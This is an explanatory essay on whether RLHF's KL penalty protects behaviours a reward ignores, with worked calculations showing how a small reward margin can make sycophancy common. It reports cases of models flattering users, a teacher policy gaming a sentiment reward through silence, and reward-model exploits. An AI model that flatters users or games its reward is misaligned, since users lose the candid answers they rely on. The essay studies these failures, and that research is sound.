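# Does a global KL penalty protect the specific behaviours a reward ignores?

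## The penalty, the reference model and the disputed claim

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Standard RLHF scores each answer and subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier, frozen copy of itself. The penalty is a single Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over whole responses. Engineers added it so that training for a high score would not ruin the model. It is less clear whether the penalty also protects a particular behaviour that the reward ignores, such as telling users when they are wrong, and researchers have made conflicting claims about this.

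### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Turning it into an assistant usually takes three more steps, and the standard example is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained another network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In the third, the fine-tuned model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model gives each answer a single number as its score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the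 fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model under training a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses.

The reward model is the weak point because it was trained on only a limited range of answers. Once the policy writes text unlike those answers, a high score may be a very poor guide to quality. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded a model for positive sentiment with no penalty for drift. Given a passage of fiction to continue, the model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

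The remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, and penalise the policy being trained for departing from it. In RLHF the reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) likewise describes the penalty's main purpose as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model. These reasons concern the reliability of the score, not the preservation of the model's honesty or manners.

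### KL divergence and its direction

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each possible response, take the natural logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by the reference policy's probability, then average these logarithms, weighting each response by how often the trained policy gives it:

KL(trained ‖ reference) = Σ trained(y) × ln [ trained(y) / reference(y) ]

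The unit is the nat, and the value is zero when the two policies are identical.

Suppose the reference policy includes a caveat in 90 per cent of its answers to some medical question, and the trained policy includes it in only half. If we ignore every other difference between the answers, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. If the trained policy never includes the caveat, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats.

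The size of the penalty depends on the order of the two policies. With the reference policy first, the even split would give a penalty of 0.37 nats and the complete loss of the caveat would give an infinite one, because the reference policy would still give answers that the trained policy never gives. RLHF puts the trained policy first because training draws its samples from that policy. Lambert explains in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on post-training, that the penalty is for putting probability where the reference would not. It is therefore large for behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows, and much smaller for the loss of behaviour that the reference policy shows only some of the time. If a caveat appeared in half the reference policy's answers, removing it entirely would give a penalty of ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

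### One number for a whole training run

Training then maximises the following, averaged over the training prompts:

expected reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger β pulls the policy more strongly towards the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) gives the same objective, although Lambert lists several recent recipes that omit the penalty.

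The KL term pools over both tokens and prompts. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio for a whole response is a sum over tokens. The reward is usually given once, at the end of the response, while the penalty builds up token by token. The penalty for a nat of divergence is the same whether it comes from a new punctuation habit or from turning "no" into "yes". The KL term is also averaged over prompts, so if questions like the medical one make up 1 per cent of the training prompts, the shift to an even split adds about 0.005 nats to the average.

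A global KL penalty, as the term is used here, puts one coefficient on the KL of whole responses across all training prompts and draws no distinction between behaviours. The total therefore doesn't show how much of the KL came from caveats, and measuring that part requires sorting the responses first. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, splits the KL divergence exactly for a simplified model with good and bad answers. One term measures the change in the proportion of bad answers, and the rest measures the changes within each group. A designer could penalise the first term alone, an option the paper analyses, but someone would then have to decide which answers count as bad. Much of the ordinary penalty's appeal is that it requires no such decision.

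Averaging over prompts scales down the reward and the KL penalty from rare prompts in the same proportion, so drift on those prompts is still penalised. On any single prompt, drift improves the objective only if the extra reward there exceeds β times the extra KL there. However, drift on rare prompts adds little to the average KL, so anyone who reads only the overall figure can miss it.

### A fixed price or a target

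A fixed β sets the price of drift and leaves the amount open. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target, a KL budget, and let β move until the measured KL matched it. After each batch their controller computes

error = (measured KL − target) / target, held between −0.2 and 0.2

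new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 10 nats, a measured KL of 11 nats raises β by 1 per cent, and a KL of 9 lowers it by 1 per cent. A KL of 15 raises β by 2 per cent, the most that one update allows, so doubling β takes about 35 updates at that rate. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description, on continuations of only 24 tokens. For summaries they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. According to Lambert, practitioners have since gone back to a small fixed β when they use the penalty at all.

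The choice between a fixed β and a KL target matters for a behaviour that only a few prompts exercise. With a fixed β, the penalty for a given change to that behaviour stays the same whatever happens on other prompts. With a target, β depends on the average KL over all prompts. If the rest of training needs little drift, the measured KL sits below the target, β falls, and the penalty for changing any behaviour shrinks, including behaviours that nobody meant to change. A large shift on 1 per cent of prompts barely raises the average, so it does little to push β back up.

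### Two views of what closeness preserves

Sycophancy is the behaviour that recurs in this debate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as affirming a user's stated or implied stance even when this conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgement. The paper measures it as the average rate at which a policy endorses the user's belief on prompts where that belief is false. Mistakes that a model makes when the prompt contains no user opinion do not count.

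On one view, a policy held close to its reference keeps whatever the reward gives it no reason to change. The idea is older than RLHF for chatbots. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network on melodies and then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory. They wanted to tune some properties "without interfering with the original probability distribution learned from data", and complained that reinforcement learning in earlier methods overwrote the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, formalised the idea by treating the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. For a system that must never curse, for example, the ideal update removes every string that contains a curse and rescales the probabilities of all other strings by the same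 factor. By the same logic, a reward that carries no evidence about honesty should leave the policy's honesty unchanged.

Ziegler and colleagues applied this view when they asked their labellers to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. The view has named defenders and some evidence behind it for fluency, but it is mostly implicit for honesty or resistance to flattery. Jaques and colleagues worked on melodies and molecules, and Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with maintaining fluency and diversity. Developers assume that the penalty will also preserve good conduct when they train such conduct into the reference policy, add the penalty and watch a single KL curve. Korbak and colleagues remarked that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood".

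The opposing view is that a policy can stay close to the reference model overall and still change one behaviour greatly, if that change adds little KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated conversation. The policy played a teacher, the language model Mixtral played the student, and the reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. A constant penalty was either too weak to counter the reward or so strong that learning never started, so the experiment used a hard cap of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns, because further silence is more likely under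 the reference model once the pattern has started. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7 per cent of pairs, and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7 per cent.

The experiment shows that a policy can concentrate a modest KL budget on a single change in behaviour. Because silence scored well under this reward, the experiment does not show that a faint preference in the reward is enough to cause such a change. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty keeps outcomes that are very unlikely under the reference policy very unlikely, and impossible ones impossible.

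An accident reported by Ziegler and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text while still keeping the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt, though its prose stayed fluent. The reward again exerted strong pressure, but this case separates the quality of the language from what the model uses it for, a distinction that the word "closeness" tends to obscure.

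Kwa and colleagues show that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not very rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score at almost no KL while its true quality is no better than the reference policy's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty is enough for good outcomes. The open-source reward models they examined looked light-tailed, though they doubted that the errors were independent. Shapira and colleagues address specific behaviours most directly. In their idealised analysis, when agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, even light training raises agreement above the reference policy's level. The penalty limits the size of this rise but does not change its direction. The rise also approaches zero where the reference policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, which counts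 in the penalty's favour.

### Indifference, mild disfavour and shared parameters

Much of the disagreement comes from running together different relations between the reward and the behaviour.

The reward may give the same score to an answer that corrects the user as to one that agrees, other things being equal. In that case, as in Korbak and colleagues' example, where the permitted strings keep their relative probabilities, the preservation view is right, at least for an ideal optimiser. But this condition is hard to meet. A reward model that doesn't measure honesty may still give higher scores to short or warm answers, and if corrections tend to be long or cold, they will tend to score lower. The condition that Shapira and colleagues derive concerns how reward and agreement vary together, whatever the designers intended.

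When a behaviour slightly lowers the reward, the penalty counteracts the pressure to drop it. How much of the behaviour is lost depends on the size of the reward difference, β, and how often the reference policy showed the behaviour. A larger β reduces the loss, but no finite β prevents it entirely, because the first small step away from the reference policy adds almost no KL.

A behaviour may also drift when the reward on the prompts that elicit it does not favour the change. The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so an update that improves its code can alter how it replies to a mistaken user. The idealised analysis leaves this out because it treats the answers to each prompt as freely adjustable. The penalty offers only partial protection, because training computes it on the training prompts. If none of them contains a user with a false belief, drift on such prompts adds nothing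 to the measured KL. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a possible instance. Its policy became worse at public language-processing benchmarks despite a KL penalty on every token, and the researchers responded by mixing the original pretraining objective back into the updates. Shared weights are a natural explanation, but the reward model may also have given low scores to the style of answer that those benchmarks require, and the loss of performance alone does not show which explanation is right.

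## A worked example: one flattering answer under one KL budget

Suppose a user shares a business plan that contains a serious arithmetic error and asks whether the plan is sound. The reference policy praises the plan and ignores the error in 10 per cent of its answers, and points out the error in the rest. The reward model scores praise slightly higher. Given a few assumptions, we can calculate exactly how often the trained policy will flatter this user and how much KL divergence that change adds. The figures below are calculated from those assumptions, not measured from any model.

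### The policy that training aims for

Treat the policy as a free choice of probabilities, one for each possible answer to this prompt, with the sole condition that they add up to one. Training looks for the probabilities that make expected reward minus β times the KL divergence as large as possible. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the calculus. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so this quantity must be the same for every answer y:

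r(y) − β × ( ln [ trained(y) / reference(y) ] + 1 )

Solving for the trained policy's probabilities gives

trained(y) = reference(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare two of them. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another and β is 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(2), or about 7.4. With a very large β the policy hardly changes, and with a very small one nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a designer who fixes a KL budget instead of β gets the same formula. The budget then determines β.

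This formula makes the Bayesian reading by Korbak and colleagues exact, with exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior, or updated belief. They show that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the trained policy to this posterior, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, or chooses only among answers tied for the top score. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

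Their reading also separates two ways training can go wrong. The designer may specify the wrong posterior, or the algorithm may fail to reach the right one. A reward model that favours flattery causes the first failure. The penalty works as intended, and the policy is a correct update on biased evidence.

### From single answers to a rate of flattery

To find the rate of flattery, add up the tilted probabilities of all flattering answers and of all candid ones. Let p be the base rate, here 10 per cent. Let m1 be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's flattering answers, and m0 the same average over its candid answers. After training, the flattering answers have total probability p × m1/Z and the candid ones (1 − p) × m0/Z. Dividing the first by the second gives the new odds of flattery, and taking logarithms gives

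new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(m1/m0)

The identity holds for any yes/no behaviour and any reward for which these averages are finite. It follows from Shapira and colleagues' formula for the change in the rate itself, p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0)/Z.

Now assume that the reward has two parts: a score s that has nothing to do with flattery, and a reward margin δ that only flattering answers receive. More exactly, s has the same distribution among the reference policy's flattering answers as among its candid ones. The average of exp(s/β) then appears in both m1 and m0 and cancels, which leaves

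shift in log-odds = δ/β

If δ is zero, the rate of flattery stays at exactly 10 per cent, however small β is and however much the policy changes in other respects. The preservation view is therefore right about behaviours for which δ is zero. But practitioners use small values of β, so even a small δ can produce a large shift, because the shift is δ divided by β.

Take δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05. According to Lambert, the open-instruct training code currently uses a β of 0.05, although the number means little without the scale of the reward. The shift is 2, so the odds of flattery rise from 1 to 9 (0.11) to 0.11 × 7.4, or about 0.82. That is a rate of 45 per cent. The KL divergence of this change is

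0.45 × ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.90) ≈ 0.41 nats

A margin of 0.1 can reflect a very weak preference. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, so a margin of 0.1 means raters choose the flattering answer in 52.5 per cent of otherwise equal pairs. Keeping flattery below 11 per cent at the same β would require a margin under about 0.005.

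The penalty does restrain the policy. At 45 per cent flattery, the extra reward is 0.035 and the penalty is 0.020. At 100 per cent, the extra reward would be 0.09, but the KL divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the penalty would be 0.115. The optimum is therefore well short of constant flattery. It would be 12 per cent with β at 0.5 and 94 per cent with β at 0.02.

*Rate or Fate?* describes how the same restraint acts over time. In its simplified model of learning, the penalty pulls the log-odds back towards the reference value at a speed of β times their distance from it. If a reward margin pushes the log-odds up at a steady speed of δ, the push and pull balance at a distance of δ/β from the reference value. When β is small, the policy takes a long time to reach that point, so a short training run may stop before the full shift has happened.

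The effect of the same shift also depends on the base rate. A shift of 2 raises a base rate of 50 per cent to 88 per cent, 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and 1 in 10,000 to about 7 in 10,000. Supervised fine-tuning that nearly eliminates flattery from the reference policy therefore adds protection beyond that of the KL penalty alone, because the later shift multiplies a very small probability.

### The same sum with a budget

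KL in nats is easier to compare across reward models than β, which depends on the scale of the reward. The total KL may also matter more than how it is controlled. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training when the KL reaches a chosen threshold.

To restate the result in nats, assume that s follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the reference policy's answers, with standard deviation σ. Tilting a Gaussian by exp(s/β) leaves its width unchanged and raises its mean by σ²/β. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is σ²/(2β²). If training spends D nats on s in this way, then 1/β equals √(2D)/σ, and

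shift in log-odds = (δ/σ) × √(2D)

The table applies this formula to a base rate of 10 per cent. The last column reverses the margin, so the reward favours candour by the same amount.

| KL spent on s (D) | Margin | Flattery after training | KL of the change in flattery | Flattery if the margin favours candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.1σ | 11.3% | 0.001 nats | 8.8% |
| 1 nat | 0.5σ | 18.4% | 0.03 nats | 5.2% |
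| 10 nats | 0.1σ | 14.8% | 0.01 nats | 6.6% |
| 10 nats | 0.5σ | 51% | 0.53 nats | 1.2% |
| 50 nats | 0.1σ | 23% | 0.07 nats | 3.9% |
| 50 nats | 0.5σ | 94% | 1.96 nats | 0.07% |

The formula is symmetric, so a penalty on overall drift limits improvements in a behaviour just as it limits damage to it. With a budget of 10 nats, a margin of 0.5σ for flattery raises the rate of flattery to 51 per cent, and the same margin for candour cuts it to 1.2 per cent.

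A smaller budget reduces the shift towards flattery, but it also reduces the intended gains from training by the same factor. Cutting D from 10 nats to 2.5 halves the shift in log-odds, so a margin of 0.5σ produces 25 per cent flattery instead of 51. It also halves the improvement in s, which is σ × √(2D). Along this curve, the shift in log-odds is always δ/σ² times the improvement in s. Changing β, the single coefficient for all behaviours, cannot alter that ratio because both effects are inversely proportional to it.

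The square-root formula helps explain why earlier experiments found that reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. Korbak and colleagues had left this question open, since the Bayesian reading did not answer it. Mroueh proves that the improvement in reward cannot exceed √(2σ²D) when the reward's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and in the Gaussian case the optimum reaches this limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows, without any assumption about the shape of the reward, that the improvement exactly equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. For a Gaussian both divergences are D, which gives the square-root formula. These results describe the best policies at different values of β, though, and a single training run need not pass through them.

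The lower rows of the table apply the Gaussian assumption far into the tail. At 10 nats, the average answer scores about 4.5 standard deviations above the reference policy's average, a level the reference policy would reach about once in 260,000 answers. Mroueh shows that the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching 10 nats that way would take the best of roughly 60,000 answers. At 50 nats, the average answer scores ten standard deviations above the reference average, and nobody could sample enough answers to check whether the distribution still looks Gaussian there, so that row is best read as an indication of direction.

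### Indifference on average is not enough

Exact preservation requires m1 to equal m0, which is a stricter condition than equal average reward. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so the spread of scores matters as well. Suppose flattering and candid answers have the same average reward, and both sets of scores are Gaussian, but the standard deviation is 10 per cent larger for the flattering ones. The difference in spread alone shifts the log-odds by

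(variance among flattering answers − variance among candid answers) / (2β²)

If β is set so that training uses 10 nats among the candid answers, this comes to 2.1, and flattery rises from 10 to 48 per cent, even though the reward model scores flattering answers no higher on average. Shapira and colleagues point out more generally that rare flattering answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change as training pressure grows. It is therefore hard to certify from average scores that a reward model is indifferent to flattery, especially when the KL budget is large.

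Real training also falls short of the ideal policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple compared three methods with the largest possible reward at each level of KL. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers with a seven-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, came close to the limit. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below it at every level tested, even after extensive tuning. They therefore moved the policy further than necessary for the reward they gained. The experiments did not track which behaviours the extra movement changed, but exact preservation at δ = 0 is a property of the ideal policy and may not hold for policies trained with PPO or GRPO.

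One likely form of extra movement is a loss of variety. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL divergence in both directions during reinforcement learning. Raising β sharply reduced the KL in the direction that training penalises. The KL in the opposite direction, which is large when the policy has dropped some kinds of answer, fell much more slowly. A low penalised KL therefore did not show that the policy had kept those kinds of answer.

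*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such losses. A network may be unable to represent the ideal tilted policy exactly, so training selects from the policies it can represent. When β is small, a slight advantage in reward can outweigh any loss of variety, and a policy that repeats one high-scoring answer is easy for a network to learn. If the policy settles on a few answers to the business-plan prompt, the rate of flattery depends on whether those answers flatter, even when the reward neither favours nor penalises flattery. The formula also leaves out drift through shared parameters.

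### How much of the budget goes to flattery

Critics of the penalty might be tempted to say that the optimiser spends its KL budget precisely on flattery, since flattery earns reward. The arithmetic does not support this. The split that *Rate or Fate?* makes for good and bad answers, an instance of what mathematicians call the chain rule, applies equally to any yes/no behaviour:

total KL = KL of the flattery rate + p′ × KL among flattering answers + (1 − p′) × KL among candid answers

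Here p′ is the rate of flattery after training. In the worked example the KL within each group is D, so the last two terms add up to D and the total KL is D plus the KL of the flattery rate. With D at 10 nats and a margin of 0.5σ, the change in flattery accounts for 0.53 of 10.53 nats, or 5 per cent. With a margin of 0.1σ, it accounts for about 0.1 per cent.

For small tilts there is a simple rule. The total KL is approximately the variance of the reward, measured over the reference policy's answers, divided by 2β². The behaviour's share of the KL is then its share of that variance:

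p(1 − p)δ² / [ σ² + p(1 − p)δ² ]

For a base rate of 10 per cent, this gives a share of 0.09 per cent when the margin is 0.1σ and 2.2 per cent when it is 0.5σ. In the second case, the exact share at 10 nats is higher than 2.2 per cent because the tilt is no longer small. Most of the KL goes to whatever accounts for most of the variation in the score, which might be length, format or correctness.

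Making flattery more common uses very little of the budget, however. Raising its rate from 10 per cent to 51 per cent adds about half a nat of KL, and even raising it to 100 per cent adds only 2.3. The silent teacher that Cohen and colleagues trained was different because one change in behaviour brought a large reward and accounted for most of the KL. In the business-plan example, someone watching the KL curve would see 10.5 nats instead of 10, a difference that would probably attract no attention given the variation between random seeds that Ziegler and colleagues found.

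### When several rewards apply

Developers often add several rewards together, and the formula then depends only on the net margin. Suppose a style reward scores the flattering answer 0.10 higher and an accuracy reward scores the candid answer 0.12 higher. The net margin is 0.02 in favour of candour, and with β at 0.05 flattery falls from 10 per cent to about 7. If the developer halves the weight of the accuracy reward to make room for another goal, the net margin becomes 0.04 in favour of flattery, which instead rises from 10 per cent to about 20. The style reward, β and the reference policy are the same in both cases. Good behaviour under one mixture of rewards is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it.

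Averaging several reward models reduces errors in the margin that average out across models, but not biases the models share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error in the reward acts on the policy through exp(error/β), so its effect grows exponentially as β falls. A mistaken bonus of δ for flattery gives the same factor exp(δ/β) as before. They also prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the result and that of the ideal reward in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, and they leave systematic bias to future work. If ten reward models each favour flattery by 0.1 because their raters did, the average also favours it by 0.1.

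### What a budget rules out

The calculations so far depend on the margin, but a KL budget also sets a limit that holds for any reward. A policy can make a behaviour with base rate p universal by dropping every answer that lacks it and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. The KL divergence is then −ln p, so D nats are enough for any behaviour with a base rate of at least exp(−D). A budget of 10 nats is enough for anything the reference policy does once in 22,000 answers, and 6 nats, the smaller of the targets that Ziegler and colleagues used, is enough for anything the reference policy does once in about 400.

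The limit is also loose for rarer behaviour. With 10 nats on a prompt, a policy could show a behaviour in about half of its answers even if the reference policy shows it in only one in a billion. A budget averaged over many prompts allows even more divergence on any one of them. For a habit such as flattery, which a reference policy shows fairly often, a policy with any budget above 2.3 nats could show it in every answer.

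This is a worst case, and it arises only if the reward strongly favours the behaviour. In the setting of the table's 10-nat rows, a behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 22,000 would need a margin of about 2.2σ to reach half of all answers. So if the margin is small, the fixed penalty is much better at stopping rare behaviour from becoming common than the limit alone suggests.

The limit also applies to distance from the reference policy, which may differ from the people it learned to imitate. Cohen and colleagues give a simple proof that a policy can be close to the reference policy but far from those people. Suppose the human writers never flatter and the reference policy, through imperfect imitation, flatters in 1 per cent of its answers. A trained policy that does the same has zero KL divergence from the reference policy and infinite KL divergence from the writers. They argue that a cautious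 imitator must leave some probability on actions the people it imitates would never take, especially in unfamiliar situations, and that reinforcement learning can then amplify those actions. Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, and they say that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. They also argue for KL over other measures of distance. For instance, a 5 per cent cap on total variation would let a behaviour the reference policy never shows appear in 5 per cent of answers, whereas any finite KL limit would rule it out because the divergence would be infinite.

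### Rewards with heavy tails

The budget formula relies on a Gaussian score and fails for the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied, where the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. Z, the average of exp(r/β), is then infinite for every β, so the closed-form optimum does not exist.

A made-up distribution shows how a policy can gain reward with almost no KL divergence. In it, an answer from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1, so the average score is 2. If a new policy raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average doubles to about 4, and the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million also doubles the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.00001 nats.

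Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave like this, using one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has seven billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with Starling alone. The scores looked roughly Gaussian for the smaller model on random text and for Starling on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify, though one of the tests again pointed to a light tail.

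Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The sequences they found were so improbable under the Llama model that including the best sequence in 1 per cent of answers would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is strong evidence against an easy exploit of this kind in the model they searched, although they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

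Flattery can become almost universal even when the reward's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee for light-tailed, independent errors covers only average true quality, and it requires true quality to be light-tailed and have no upper bound. The worked example meets these conditions if s is the true quality and the bonus for flattery is the error. As β falls, s keeps rising, but the rate of flattery approaches 100 per cent. The guarantee does not prevent this because flattery contributes nothing to average quality.

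## Measured case: how often reward models favour agreement

The worked example assumed that the reward model scores flattery slightly higher. Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models do this. They used reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user, across thousands of questions in which the user had voiced an opinion. They found a reward tilt, where the agreeing answers scored higher on average, on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then tested their theory's prediction that selecting high-scoring answers makes a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

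### From reward tilt to behaviour

Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's view and 0 for one that does not. For the ideal policy of the worked example, the average of A on a single prompt changes by

Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages, all taken over the reference policy's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(r/β). (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their formulas look different.) The same theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, including a graded score for how strongly an answer agrees.

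The formula doesn't depend on the training run, so before training starts, a developer could sample answers from the reference policy, score them, and estimate which way a behaviour will move.

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers) / β

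Under such weak optimisation, the reward tilt alone decides the direction of the change.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that is nearly certain of its answer hardly changes. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β at 1, agreement rises by 2.5 percentage points if the base rate is 50 per cent, but by only 0.1 points if it is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

Under strong optimisation, rare high scores can reverse the effect that average scores predict. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 and occasionally score much more. If one correction in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0, agreeing answers score 0.95 higher on average. From a base rate of 10 per cent, agreement then rises to 14 per cent with β at 2 and 11 per cent with β at 1, but falls below 1 per cent with β at 0.5 because the rare high-scoring corrections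 dominate. A tilt measured from averages is therefore a less reliable guide when training is heavy.

### How raters' choices produce the tilt

To trace a reward model's preference for agreement back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues use pairs in which raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. They calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each pair, then take the mean over all pairs. With unlimited data and a reward model that can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this mean equals the mean difference in reward between the agreeing and correcting answers.

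Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth wins only 2 per cent. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds, and so the reward gap, slightly favour correction.

Real choices may also not fit a single scale of scores. In one example with four answers, the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward will also favour agreement if the raters' average tilt towards it is large enough compared with the reward model's error. For instance, if win rates lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the model's estimates of them are off by 2 percentage points on average, a tilt above 0.22 is enough, which is about the log-odds of a 55.5 per cent preference.

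Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is stronger when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, but they don't test this.

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found a preference for agreement in real data. It used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a logistic regression predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features. The regression was right on 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed an answer's chance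 of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

A 6-point advantage corresponds to a reward margin of 0.24, more than twice the margin in the worked example. But the regression estimates this advantage for answers that are equal in other respects, and crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness. An answer that endorses a false belief gains from agreeing and loses from being untruthful, so its net margin can be positive or negative.

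Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, qualified the finding by checking whether agreement was appropriate. They had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's grades matched the majority human label on 92 per cent of 299 test items. Besides HH-RLHF, they examined Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

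| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is thus a preference for agreeing with people who are right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite *ELEPHANT*, in which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of sycophancy that includes protecting the user's self-image. In four datasets, preferred answers showed significantly more of it than rejected ones, but the differences were small.

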